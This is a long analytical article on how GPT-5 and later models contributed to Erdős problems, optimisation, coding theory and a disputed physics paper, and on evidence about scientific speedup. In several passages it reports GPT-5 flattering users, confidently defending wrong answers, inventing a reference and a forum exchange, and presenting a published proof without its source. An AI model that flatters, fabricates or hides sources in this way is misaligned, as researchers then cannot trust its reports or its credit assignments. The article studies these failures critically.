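Sawhney and Sellke call problem 848 "genuinely open". Erdős posed it in 1992, asking how many whole numbers up to some limit you can choose so that multiplying any two of them, or any one by itself, and adding 1 always gives a number divisible by a square such as 4, 9 or 25.

One good choice is 7, 32, 57 and so on, in steps of 25. The product of any two is one less than a multiple of 25. For example, 7 × 32 + 1 is 225, or 9 × 25. This sequence contains 4% of all the numbers, as does the one that starts from 18. Erdős asked whether this is the best possible.

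Wouter van Doorn had shown on Bloom's site that no choice can use more than about 10.5%, at least when the limit is large. His argument used only the product of each number with itself, and Sawhney wanted to use the other products too. In his prompt, which drew on a comment by Stijn Cambie, Sawhney already suggested where the argument was wasteful and what kind of analysis might help.

After 21 minutes, GPT-5 Pro proposed a new idea. Suppose the chosen numbers include an outsider, one that is in neither the sequence from 7 nor the one from 18. The outsider times any member of those sequences, plus 1, is never a multiple of 25, so some other square must divide it. That happens for only about 37% of the members. A single outsider therefore rules out most of the two best sequences, and the maximum falls to about 5.5%.

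GPT-5 tried to complete the proof but made numerous errors, so Sawhney did the rest. If the outsider is even, the product plus 1 is odd, so 4 cannot divide it either. The maximum drops to 3.8%, below the 4% that Erdős's sequence achieves, so a best choice contains no even outsiders. Similar arguments rule out the odd ones. The proof covers every sufficiently large limit, and Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 848* credits it to Sawhney.

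Sawhney and Sellke describe GPT-5's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". In a short note on the proof, Sawhney also credits van Doorn, Cambie and a third commenter, Weisenberg, with substantial progress. Weil simplified this in his announcement on OpenAI's website, *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025), where he said that the two mathematicians had been "stuck on the final step" until GPT-5 supplied an idea. His account omits the three commenters and places the model's contribution at the end of the proof instead of in the middle.

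### The other new results

The paper reports four new results in mathematics, including one on problem 848. Christian Coester of Oxford obtained another of them while studying a game in which a player must move as little as possible but stay inside a region that changes every turn. From a single prompt, GPT-5 showed that one natural strategy can perform arbitrarily badly. A step in its argument was wrong, but Coester found it easy to repair. GPT-5 also proposed splitting a high-dimensional version of the game into separate planes, which raised the 1993 limit on any strategy's performance by about 11%.

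Bubeck, Sellke and their OpenAI colleague Steven Yin left more of the work to the model. They built GPT-5 into software designed for mathematical research and first tried it on a few Erdős problems, "but with no success". Weil had claimed in October that GPT-5 had solved open Erdős problems, and in this test by OpenAI's own researchers it failed at a similar task.

They then turned to an open problem about trees, which are networks without loops. Any connected piece of five points in a tree is a path, a star or a Y shape. Bubeck and Nati Linial had conjectured that if Y, P and S are the numbers of Y shapes, paths and stars, then 29Y − 42P − 144S never exceeds a fixed constant. The software produced a proof. People only wrote the prompts, rejected a few incorrect attempts and did some light editing.

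The fourth result answers a question from a 2012 machine learning conference about a network that grows one point at a time. Each point has a weight of either 1 or w, with equal probability, and a new point's chance of linking to an existing point is proportional to the total weight of the existing point's neighbours. The question was whether w can be worked out from a single snapshot that doesn't show the weights. GPT-5 proposed counting the points with only one link. As the network grows, their share approaches 3(w + 1)² / (2(w + 2)(2w + 1)), which rises from 2/3 when the two weights are equal towards 3/4 when w is very large, so w can be worked out from the share. People filled in some details of the proof. Another part of the original question was how quickly such an estimate becomes accurate. The authors believe their method would show this, but they did not work it out.

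### Errors, flattery and a proof already in print

The authors warn in their introduction that GPT-5 "can confidently make mistakes, ardently defend them", and that small changes to a prompt may change the result. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist who had since joined OpenAI, asked GPT-5 for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a black hole, and it wrongly answered that there were none. It found them only after he gave it an easier version as a warm-up. Sawhney and Sellke found that GPT-5 often overlooked "obvious" examples that rule out an approach. They suspect this is because mathematicians seldom write down why an approach fails.

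Gowers found GPT-5 most useful for precise questions. He wanted to build networks that look random but lack the large, fully interconnected clusters that random networks normally contain. He proposed three constructions, and within seconds GPT-5 Pro gave him a reason to reject each one, always after first praising the idea. When his ideas were vaguer, it tended to reply that they worked and to supply details that proved wrong when examined. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user instead of correcting them. It also once gave him an invented reference. When he complained, it named a real and highly relevant paper but got the authors wrong. He compared its role to that of a knowledgeable research supervisor whose contribution does not merit co-authorship.

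The clearest warning comes from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, two researchers who had been curious about a question in coding theory for years. Imagine a record of which pairs in a group of n people are linked. The record is a clique if its links join every pair within some subgroup and nobody else. You can impose rules, each requiring the number of links among particular pairs to be even, and the question is how few rules will exclude every clique. For three people, it is enough to require that the total number of links be even, because a clique has either one link or three. For four people, that rule doesn't exclude the clique containing the whole group, which has six links, so you need a second rule.

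It is fairly easy to show that about n rules always suffice. GPT-5 first claimed that this was also the minimum and offered several faulty arguments for it. It also invented an online forum exchange in which one of the two researchers had asked the question and been told that the answer was n. When the researchers challenged it, GPT-5 produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 rules, rounded down, are necessary. They then found a way to use exactly that many without its help.

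The researchers were excited to have a complete answer, half of it from GPT-5, but soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result almost three years earlier. GPT-5's half of the proof was identical to his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro afresh whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper.

They concluded that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. It may instead have arrived at the argument independently, since the key step is a classical theorem, and its output doesn't show which happened. Either way, GPT-5 was excellent at finding papers on request but didn't mention the relevant one when asked for a proof. The error was the reverse of Weil's in October, since this time the model left out the reference and two experts mistook a known proof for a new one.

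It is therefore reasonable to ask how carefully the authors checked their own four results against earlier work. Bubeck had co-written both earlier papers on the tree problem, which was a good safeguard for that result. For the others, readers must rely largely on the authors' knowledge of their fields.

### The wording after October

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes "previously published solutions to 10 problems not previously marked as known", where Weil had written of "previously unsolved" problems. He had also said that GPT-5 "made" progress on eleven others, which the paper describes as progress "in the existing literature". Both of the paper's phrases are accurate and hard to misread. Weil is one of its fourteen authors, so he put his name to the correction, although the part on literature search does not mention his post.

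The November paper also describes Bubeck's optimization proof more fully than Weil did when he advertised it in September. The proof concerns the largest step an algorithm can take downhill while its progress still slows steadily. The original paper guaranteed this for steps up to 1/L, where L measures how abruptly the slope can change, and GPT-5 raised the limit to 1.5/L. But the mathematicians who wrote the original paper had already posted a second version with the best possible limit, 1.75/L. Bubeck inspected the record of GPT-5's reasoning to make sure it had not looked this up. By his estimate, some experts could have matched GPT-5's improvement in hours and most in a few days.

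The paper retains some of the October enthusiasm. It calls the four results "modest in scope but profound in implication" and claims that finding the old papers required "a genuine understanding of mathematics". Weil was more measured on the podcast. He said that GPT-5 could prove things that humans had not proved, though perhaps not yet things that humans could not prove, and that on questions at the limit of their abilities such models "tend to still be wrong a lot". He suggested that if a model gets a problem right one time in twenty, a user might have to ask about ten times to have the odds in their favour. It would take fourteen attempts to have a better than even chance of at least one correct answer, and the user would still have to recognize it among the wrong ones.

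### Case studies as evidence

Weil acknowledged in the announcement that the cases were "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample". Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that he considered the work more a series of case studies than a scientific paper, because it lacked the detail needed to repeat the experiments and did not examine what other approaches would have achieved. He still thought the abilities it showed were "miles ahead" of those of a year earlier.

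One correct example is enough to show that GPT-5 can contribute to a new proof, but selected successes don't show how often it will help a mathematician. Bubeck reports that his optimization proof came from his first experiment of the kind, and the conference problem was the first that he, Sellke and Yin tried from that source. These details are useful because a model that rarely succeeds is unlikely to succeed on several first attempts. But the same researchers don't say how many times they failed on Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, a database of AI attempts at such problems later showed success rates of only one or two percent, and Tao warned that people rarely publish negative results.

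A bigger weakness is that nobody gave the same 700 problems to a comparison group, such as an older model or mathematicians with a search engine and equal time. The "open" labels are a rough substitute, but the solution to problem 339 was easy to find, which suggests that some of the human searches behind those labels were not very thorough.

The estimates of time saved are weaker still, because they come from the users. Brian Spears, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, estimated that six hours with GPT-5 on a fusion problem had replaced six person-months of work, "a compression of about a factor of 1000". Six months of full-time work is roughly 1,000 hours, so by his own figures the factor is about 170.

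The four new proofs had been checked by their own authors, several of whom worked for OpenAI, which sells the model. Readers can take less on trust with the literature search, because anyone with access to a good library can look up the ten papers. Bloom, who had publicly corrected Weil, also had no reason to accept a reference that did not answer the question.

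## The January 2026 interview: GPT-5 as a sparring partner, not an oracle

### Who said "sparring partner"?

The phrase comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil*, an article about Weil's January 2026 interview with Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review. The article attributes the idea to Weil but doesn't put the words in quotation marks. The "oracle" half comes from Heaven, who had written in his own words that GPT-5 is not an oracle. Weil may never have called GPT-5 a sparring partner, since a web search for the phrase with his name leads only to The Decoder's article.

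Weil's own word was "collaborator". On OpenAI's podcast in November 2025, he had described a collaborator that works around the clock, "has infinite patience" and has read nearly every scientific paper. He used the word again in OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), a report on how researchers use ChatGPT, published the same month as the interview.

The Decoder's phrase "sparring partner" suggests more pushback than "collaborator" would, and more than Weil described. In the interview, he talked more about exchanging ideas and pointing researchers in new directions than about challenging them. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim thinks these models don't push back.

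### Weil's case for a fallible assistant

Weil now defended the kind of result he had misdescribed in October. He said that finding an existing answer that people have forgotten is often enough, because researchers then don't waste time on a solved problem. He called this "an acceleration all of its own".

The ten recovered papers partly support him. A recovered answer saves time only if somebody was going to work on the question, and few people were working on the more obscure problems on Bloom's list. The benefit is clearer in a story that Alex Lupsasca, the black hole physicist who joined OpenAI, told on the podcast. He pasted an unusual equation from his research into ChatGPT and asked whether it had seen the equation before. It gave him the equation's name and a paper about it.

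Weil also valued the model's breadth. Anyone can find a human collaborator in a neighbouring field, he said, but not "a thousand collaborators in all thousand adjacent fields that might matter".

He did not expect a game-changing discovery soon. "I don't think models are there yet", he said, though he was optimistic that they might get there. He added that his team's mission was to accelerate science, which did not require an "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field". In its January report, OpenAI likewise judged that GPT-5.2, released in December, could often combine known methods into a proof, but that inventing a new kind of mathematics, as Newton did with calculus, was beyond current models.

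This is a sensible standard, since almost no human research is at Einstein's level either. It is also a harder standard to check. Everyone would notice a revolution in physics, but to show that science has sped up, you need to know how fast it would have gone without the model. (The caution about big discoveries dated quickly, at least in mathematics, where OpenAI reported a far stronger result that May.)

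Weil defended the model's mistakes with an argument from a colleague who used to be a mathematics professor. The colleague had told him, about bouncing ideas off somebody, "I'm wrong 90% of the time and that's kind of the point". Both people are guessing and hope that one of the guesses leads to something useful.

To serve as a sparring partner, GPT-5 should not present its guesses as facts. Weil said that OpenAI was working to make the model tell scientists "Here's something to consider" where it had previously said "Here's the answer". He called this quality "epistemological humility". He also suggested feeding an answer back into the model for criticism, because it often finds mistakes in its first answer.

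### What it costs to be wrong 90% of the time

Whether a colleague like that is useful depends on how long it takes to reject a bad idea. Suppose an idea is right with probability p, a right idea saves you v hours, and checking any idea takes c hours. On average, checking saves time if p × v is greater than c. If p is 10%, a right idea has to save more than ten times as long as a check takes.

Ten ideas take less than an hour to check if you can dismiss a bad one in five minutes, and the one good idea may save you a week. If each check takes a full working day, you spend two weeks to save one week.

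Ernest Ryu, a mathematician whose story OpenAI tells in its January report, was in the first situation. He worked with ChatGPT from eight to midnight on three consecutive evenings, on an open problem about a well-known way of speeding up optimization. He had picked a version that others had attempted but that might have a short proof. The first proof contained a calculation mistake. Ryu corrected it, kept the steps that were right, dropped the dead ends and pushed the model towards other approaches until one of them worked. He estimates that he explored the possibilities three to ten times faster than he would have alone. Before he told anyone, he "more than triple-checked" the argument and had a student verify it. (He has since joined OpenAI.)

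Ryu is an expert in optimization, and a short proof is quick to read, but testing one idea in a laboratory may take months. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

The calculation so far assumes every check is correct. When errors are subtle, some wrong ideas get through, and the high starting error rate then matters a great deal. The table assumes the person checking accepts every correct idea and misses some wrong ones.

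| Share of wrong ideas the checker misses | Accepted ideas that are wrong, if 90% were wrong to begin with | Accepted ideas that are wrong, if 10% were wrong to begin with |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 47% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 64% | 2.2% |

A checker who misses one wrong idea in ten is doing fairly well, but nearly half of the ideas they accept from a colleague who is wrong 90% of the time will still be wrong. The same checker would rarely accept a wrong idea from a colleague who is usually right.

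The professor was describing a conversation, where people who miss a bad idea in the afternoon will probably reject it the next morning. The comparison gets weaker as the work approaches publication, because fewer checks remain and other people start to build on the result.

Weil's advice to users makes the sorting even harder. In November he pointed out that, to a user, a problem the model solves one time in twenty looks much like one it can't solve. Someone who gives up after three attempts will see no correct answer 86% of the time. He therefore recommended patience and said his team was looking for ways to spare users the repetition. But at that success rate, repeated attempts produce, on average, nineteen wrong answers for every right one. Even a careful reader who misses only one wrong answer in twenty would accept about as many wrong answers as right ones.

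### Humility is not calibration

A cautious tone may help a little, since people probably check "something to consider" more carefully than "the answer". But they can't use it to decide which ideas to check first. Suppose the model offers a hundred ideas, ten of them good, and introduces them all with the same modest phrase. The researcher has to check all hundred. If the model instead marks twenty as promising, and eight of the ten good ones are among them, the researcher can check just those twenty, and 40% of them will be good.

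The second model is better calibrated, meaning that how confident it sounds more closely matches how often it is right. The Decoder describes OpenAI's plan as "dialing down" the model's confidence, which on its own would produce the first model. Weil may also have had calibration in mind, because "epistemological humility" could refer to either.

In its January report, OpenAI cites ChemBench, a test of language models on more than 2,700 questions written by experts, published in Nature Chemistry in 2025. The leading models did better than human chemists on average, but they struggled with some basic tasks and made overconfident errors. The models tested were older than GPT-5.2.

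OpenAI gives accuracy scores for GPT-5.2 but no calibration scores. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-style mathematics problems. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model's responses to the other 69% included any sign of doubt, which a mathematician would want to know. It credits GPT-5.2 with "more systematic verification habits" but doesn't measure them.

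So OpenAI's own account contains little evidence that it had built the promised humility into the model by then. Weil said only that his team was spending "a bunch of time" on it, and The Decoder doubted whether this would go beyond rhetoric. OpenAI split up the team three months later.

The company could also have been humbler in its own writing. In the same report, it says GPT-5 Pro found the symmetries of Lupsasca's black hole equation in about 18 minutes "with minimal guidance", but omits the model's first, wrong answer and the warm-up problem that followed. Two months earlier, Weil had called this failure "a really important point" on the podcast, because researchers needed to know that the first attempt often goes wrong.

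### The paper in Physics Letters B

A dispute among physicists shows how a subtle error can go unnoticed. In late 2025 the theoretical physicist Steve Hsu announced the first research article in his field whose main idea had come from a language model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, promoted it. Physics Letters B had accepted the paper after peer review, an outside check that was missing in October.

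Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a system's state is a combination of possibilities and each possibility develops as if the others were not there. Some physicists, including Steven Weinberg, have explored nonlinear versions, in which how a system develops also depends on its state as a whole, for example on the average result a measurement would give. In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), Hsu asks whether such theories are compatible with relativity.

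According to relativity, observers can disagree about which of two events came first if the events are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other. A calculation must therefore give the same result in either order. GPT-5 proposed using this as a test. You advance the quantum state at one point and then at a distant one, repeat the procedure in the opposite order, and see whether the results agree. (In symbols, the condition is [δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)]|Ψ⟩ = 0, where |Ψ⟩ is the state on a slice through space and time, and δ/δσ(x) describes the effect of pushing the slice forward at the point x.)

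Oppenheim (2025), of University College London, argues in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* that this tests the wrong property. He compared three linear theories with their nonlinear counterparts and found that the test's result depends only on whether a theory is local, meaning that the formula governing its development adds up contributions from single points.

| | Linear theory | Nonlinear theory |
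|---|---|---|
| Local | passes | passes |
| Nonlocal | fails | fails |

The local nonlinear theory that passes GPT-5's test is Weinberg's, which Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown some 35 years earlier to conflict with relativity. In their argument, Alice and Bob each hold one of a pair of entangled particles whose spins always turn out to be opposite. Before anyone measures, the average spin of Bob's particle is zero, so any influence on it that is proportional to this average is also zero. If Alice then measures her particle and finds that it points up, Bob's must point down. Its average spin is no longer zero, so the influence switches on immediately, however far away he is. GPT-5's test doesn't account for entanglement, so it cannot detect this problem.

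Hsu and the journal's referees had missed this flaw. Oppenheim, a specialist who was already looking for faults, also missed it at first. In his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he originally complained only that the paper was unnecessary, because physicists had known the answer for 35 years, and wrote that he had no reason to think it wrong. On 7 December he added that closer inspection had revealed "a more significant problem".

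In February 2026, three months after Hsu's paper appeared, Lajos Diósi published a second objection, *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026). He too says that Hsu's central claim is wrong, but for a different reason. Oppenheim holds that nonlinear theories break the symmetry that relativity requires, whereas Diósi finds that Hsu's equation keeps that symmetry but violates causality, the rule that no influence travels faster than light.

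Replying under Oppenheim's post, Hsu pointed to a newer nonlinear theory by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran. As Hsu understood it, they believed their theory escaped Gisin and Polchinski's argument, but it fails GPT-5's test. Hsu suggested that the test might therefore be "more powerful than you think". Oppenheim answers in his paper that the theory fails because it is nonlocal, which again is unrelated to its nonlinearity.

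Other physicists disagreed about how bad this was. Nirmalya Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, called the central idea neat and said he would have been impressed if a graduate student had suggested it, but he noted gaps in the model's knowledge of the literature. Peter Woit, in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, thought Oppenheim "far too optimistic" and feared that a huge number of such papers would overwhelm the field. One of Woit's readers thought it was harsh to call the paper nonsense. She had used GPT Pro for months and thought it had become quite good at physics, though it lacked originality and tended to guess at the mathematics.

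Hsu also credits GPT-5 differently in two places. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he writes that the main idea originated "de novo from GPT-5". In the journal paper's acknowledgements, he doesn't mention this and says he used AI models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". Oppenheim nonetheless praises Hsu for his openness about the model's part, which allowed others to learn from the case.

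### Oppenheim's objection

Oppenheim's broader complaint is that chatbot training rewards pleasing the user. Companies tune chatbots partly on people's reactions to their answers, and people like being agreed with. Researchers, he argues, need "adversarial critics who point out flaws rather than polish prose". If he is right, GPT-5 makes a poor sparring partner even if it phrases its suggestions modestly.

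He tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as critics by asking them to review Hsu's paper. None of them identified the error, and they recognized it only after he explicitly pointed it out. GPT-5.1 then replied that his challenge was "exactly the right one". In his blog post, he writes that Gemini praised the paper as a breakthrough but changed its verdict as soon as he mentioned the earlier work.

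This is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that sycophancy was the cause. A good human referee would also change their mind when shown a correct objection. To tell the two apart, Oppenheim would have had to give the models a false objection too and see whether they agreed as readily. He doesn't report doing so, or how many times he repeated his tests. Sycophancy also wouldn't explain why GPT-5.1's output said that the paper made no new contribution.

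Another of his experiments points to a different weakness. He gave a model a Nature paper by Aziz and Howl, which claims that classical gravity can produce entanglement. He and his colleagues believe the paper is badly flawed, but the model praised it. He then told the model that the paper had at least two significant mistakes, and it couldn't find them. Sycophancy cannot explain this failure, because agreeing with him at that point meant finding fault. The model apparently lacked the ability to spot the mistakes. When he supplied his group's critique, it agreed that the paper was fatally flawed.

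The two weaknesses need different remedies. Changing how a company rewards its models might fix flattery, but a model that can't detect an error has to get better at physics. Timothy Gowers's experience fits this distinction, since GPT-5 Pro flattered him but still gave him sound reasons to reject his three constructions.

Oppenheim sees some value in criticism from AI. He used Claude Opus 4.5 to polish his own paper and to simulate a round of peer review, and he thanks the simulated referees for improving it.

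### The model as its own critic

Weil's proposal to "hook the model up as its own critic" could still make a large difference. If we start again with a hundred ideas, ten of them right, a critic that catches 80% of the wrong ideas and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones would pass nine right ideas and 18 wrong ones. The share of right ideas reaching the researcher would rise from a tenth to a third. A second critic with the same success rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would leave about eight right ideas and four wrong ones.

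If the second critic has the same blind spots as the first, however, the extra round removes none of the 18 wrong ideas. Those 18 are also likely to be the most convincing of the original 90, so they may be harder for a person to catch.

Hsu had already tried something stronger than Weil's proposal. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he uses a "Generate-Verify" protocol, in which one model proposes an idea and a second model checks it. He used GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-Max extensively to calculate and find errors. Although three companies had trained these models separately, the mistaken test still got through their checks. Models from different companies learn from much of the same scientific literature, so their mistakes may be far from independent. Hsu compares working with AI to collaborating with a "brilliant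 but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss.

A critic can also find faults that don't exist. In November 2026 a widely shared post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined the claim. The project screened about 50,000 papers, mostly for superficial signs such as plagiarism and leftover chatbot text, and found very little. The 872 errors came from 659 papers that the model examined in detail.

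Durrett is a computer scientist, so he asked a colleague, the astrophysicist Paul Torrey, to look at a few of the errors in papers he knew. The first concerned a statement that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and not an error. The model's proposed correction was hardly readable and put too much weight on a single calibration method that specialists generally avoid relying on. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors are the AI's own, and that people ended up correcting the AI. Torrey checked too few to show what proportion are false, and he is not neutral, since he co-wrote one of the papers that the project cites as a critique.

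Mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, a program that has none of these habits. In its January report, OpenAI admits that language models have long produced arguments that look right but contain subtle gaps. It describes a partial fix, in which GPT-5.2 writes a proof in ordinary language and Aristotle, another company's AI system, translates it into Lean for checking. This should catch a gap in the reasoning, but it would not have caught the flaw Oppenheim found in Hsu's paper. Oppenheim accepts that the calculations are technically correct but objects that they answer a different question from the one Hsu meant to ask.

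### Do scientists work faster?

Weil's standard was acceleration, so the natural test is whether scientists get more done with these models. The main evidence in OpenAI's January report, subtitled "From biology to black holes, ChatGPT is accelerating research", is a count of messages. From a random sample of anonymized conversations, the company estimated that weekly messages on advanced science and mathematics grew 47% during 2025, from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million. About 1.3 million people a week were sending them. A message counted as advanced if it was research-oriented and needed at least graduate-level expertise to answer.

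These figures show that many people find ChatGPT useful enough to keep asking it things, but not that anyone's research went faster. A wrong answer that takes ten follow-up messages to sort out adds more to the total than a right answer that needs none. OpenAI also doesn't say how fast ChatGPT's overall traffic grew, so readers can't tell whether science's share of it rose or fell.

Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and several other universities published better evidence in the study *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026). They analysed 15 million interactions with Gemini and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they mostly put the time back into research.

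Scientists in the same survey reported that untested hypotheses were piling up, that checking AI output took a substantial amount of time, and that research was tilting towards safer questions. This is what one would expect from the 90% argument when ideas become easier to produce but no easier to test. Google sells Gemini, so its researchers had no commercial reason to look for a bottleneck, which makes this part of their findings more credible.

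Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the delay is most obvious in experimental work, where AI helps less. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do well.

In November 2026 OpenAI published its own study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. All three authors work for OpenAI, and two also hold university posts. In a survey, 251 of the scientists estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI for the same quality, with the largest gain in coding.

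About 45% of them said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited AI's value, according to Xu (许, 2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese report on Nature's coverage of the study. Without an earlier figure for comparison, we can't tell whether OpenAI's models had become better calibrated since Weil's interview, but checking was still a burden ten months later, even for people who had signed up to use the product.

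The messages also give some idea of whether scientists treat ChatGPT as an oracle. Liao and colleagues found that when scientists develop a specific research question, they usually bring the idea themselves and ask the model to refine or evaluate it. After about a third of all requests, they asked it to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did so more often when the task needed more expertise. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 智东西, breaks down the messages about research ideas. About 36% asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea, 35% gave it a specific problem to help with, and 23% asked it to suggest research questions.

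This is much closer to Weil's description than to an oracle, and it is also where sycophancy does the most harm. Someone who asks a model to improve a bad idea may get back the same idea, better written. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant whom Xu quotes, is more worried about the scientists who ask for new ideas, because they may all end up working on the same fashionable topics. She was also uneasy that more than a quarter of the scientists had used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts, which many journals restrict or forbid. If referees rely on models that miss other models' errors, peer review will stop fewer papers like Hsu's.

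Both surveys rely on scientists' self-reports. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told Nature that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. OpenAI also advertised that 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. That figure is a forecast. EconoTimes pointed out in *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) that it comes from a question about an imaginary discovery that would take ten years without AI.

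Even at face value, the estimates are well below OpenAI's ambition. Doing 25 years of science in five means going five times as fast. Someone who saves seven hours of a forty-hour week works about 1.2 times as fast, and OpenAI's respondents estimated their own speedup at 1.9 times. That speedup also doesn't apply to a whole project. If a year's work is half desk work and half experiments, and AI makes only the desk work 1.9 times as fast, the project still takes a little over nine months.

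## The January 2026 Erdős proofs and Weil's other claims until his departure

While Weil was describing GPT-5 as a fallible assistant, people outside OpenAI were getting new proofs from a later version. Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, became friends on a chat server about AI in the summer of 2025. In December they began giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. The model made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were, which Barreto described to Quanta Magazine as "gaslighting".

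Price asked a chatbot for a solution, had a fresh copy of the chatbot check it, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. Weil recommended much the same method in his interview. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results himself, so with Barreto's help he looks for mathematicians who will.

### Problem 333 on Christmas Day

Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which is about sums of sets of whole numbers. He wrote that "to the best of our knowledge" this was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem fully autonomously when no human had solved it. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

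Barreto admitted the mistake at once. He said it was the second time this had happened to him, called it "gut-wrenching", and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly. Like Weil, he had announced an old result as new. But he had hedged his claim and posted it where specialists would test it, and he was right that GPT-5.2 had written a proof. In October, GPT-5 had only found existing papers.

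### Problem 728

Ten days later Barreto had a better candidate. The factorial n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. If a and b add up to n or less, then a! × b! divides n! exactly. Problem 728, from a paper Erdős wrote with three colleagues, concerns the case where a + b exceeds n by some amount k. Then a! × b! may not divide n!, but it may still divide n! × k!, and the problem is to find how large k can be.

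If a = 8, b = 6 and n = 12, then k = 2. Here 12! is 16.5 times 8! × 6!, so 8! × 6! does not divide it, but 12! × 2! is 33 times 8! × 6!.

Without some limit on a and b, the question is trivial. If a equals n, for example, the two sides are equal whatever k is. Tao wrote that Erdős had misformulated the problem, and that users of Bloom's site had worked out what he probably meant within only the previous few months. In their version, a and b must both lie between fixed fractions of n, such as 10% and 90%, and the question is whether k can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n.

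The software engineer Nat Sothanaphan (2026) gives a day-by-day account in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. On 4 January, Barreto announced a first proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument in ordinary language, and Aristotle, a system made by the startup Harmonic, had translated it into Lean. The problem statement on the site was still vague, and other users counted the proof as a partial result because they concluded that it answered only one reading. On 5 January, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they now agreed on. It replied that it could, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a complete Lean proof of that version.

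Besides translating GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, Aristotle automatically fixed some minor errors in it, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Sothanaphan therefore credits the combination of the two systems, only one of which belongs to OpenAI.

For a while, some users believed that the second attempt had relied on a human's mathematical observation. Barreto explained that it had not, and Tao vouched for him. Tao said that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on the first attempt. People had chosen the problem, decided what it meant and told the model that its first answer was not enough, but they had not supplied any of the argument, which is the usual test of autonomy for these results. If Erdős's question was badly posed, though, working out the right question was part of the mathematics, and the users of Bloom's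 site did that part.

### How the proof works

The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition is then that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from N. In the example above, m is 6, and 28 divides 924.

You can check this one prime at a time. Ernst Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For example, 6 is 110 in base 2, and adding 110 to itself takes two carries, so C(12, 6) = 924 is divisible by 2 exactly twice.

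Most large numbers m have many large digits in every small base, so doubling m produces many carries, and C(2m, m) is divisible by high powers of every small prime. A choice of m can still fail if one of the k numbers just above it is divisible by an unusually high power of some prime. Primes above 2k never cause this failure. For smaller primes, the proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that produce too few carries or have such a number among the next k. When M is large enough, these bad values don't fill the interval, so at least one m works for every prime at once. This gives examples in which k is as close as you like to any chosen multiple of log n.

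### The search for earlier solutions

A volunteer called KoishiChan then looked for an older solution. KoishiChan had often found one for problems that AI had supposedly solved, but this time found nothing. Sothanaphan points out that nobody can prove that no earlier paper solved the problem.

Some published work came very close, though. In 1968 a journal printed solutions to another question by Erdős. They showed that for almost every m, the product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divides C(2m, m) if k is a small enough multiple of log m. C(m + k, k) is that product divided by k!, so it divides C(2m, m) too. Sothanaphan calls the 1968 result close in spirit to the new proof, but it already settles problem 728 for small multiples of log n. The new proof extends the answer to all multiples.

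The mathematician Carl Pomerance had also used Kummer's theorem in a 2015 paper to show that for any fixed k, m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost every m. Forum users asked him about the AI proof. On 11 January he replied that a similar result should follow from modifying his own argument and adding a lemma identical to one in the new proof. He then wrote a short note that does this and gets a slightly stronger bound.

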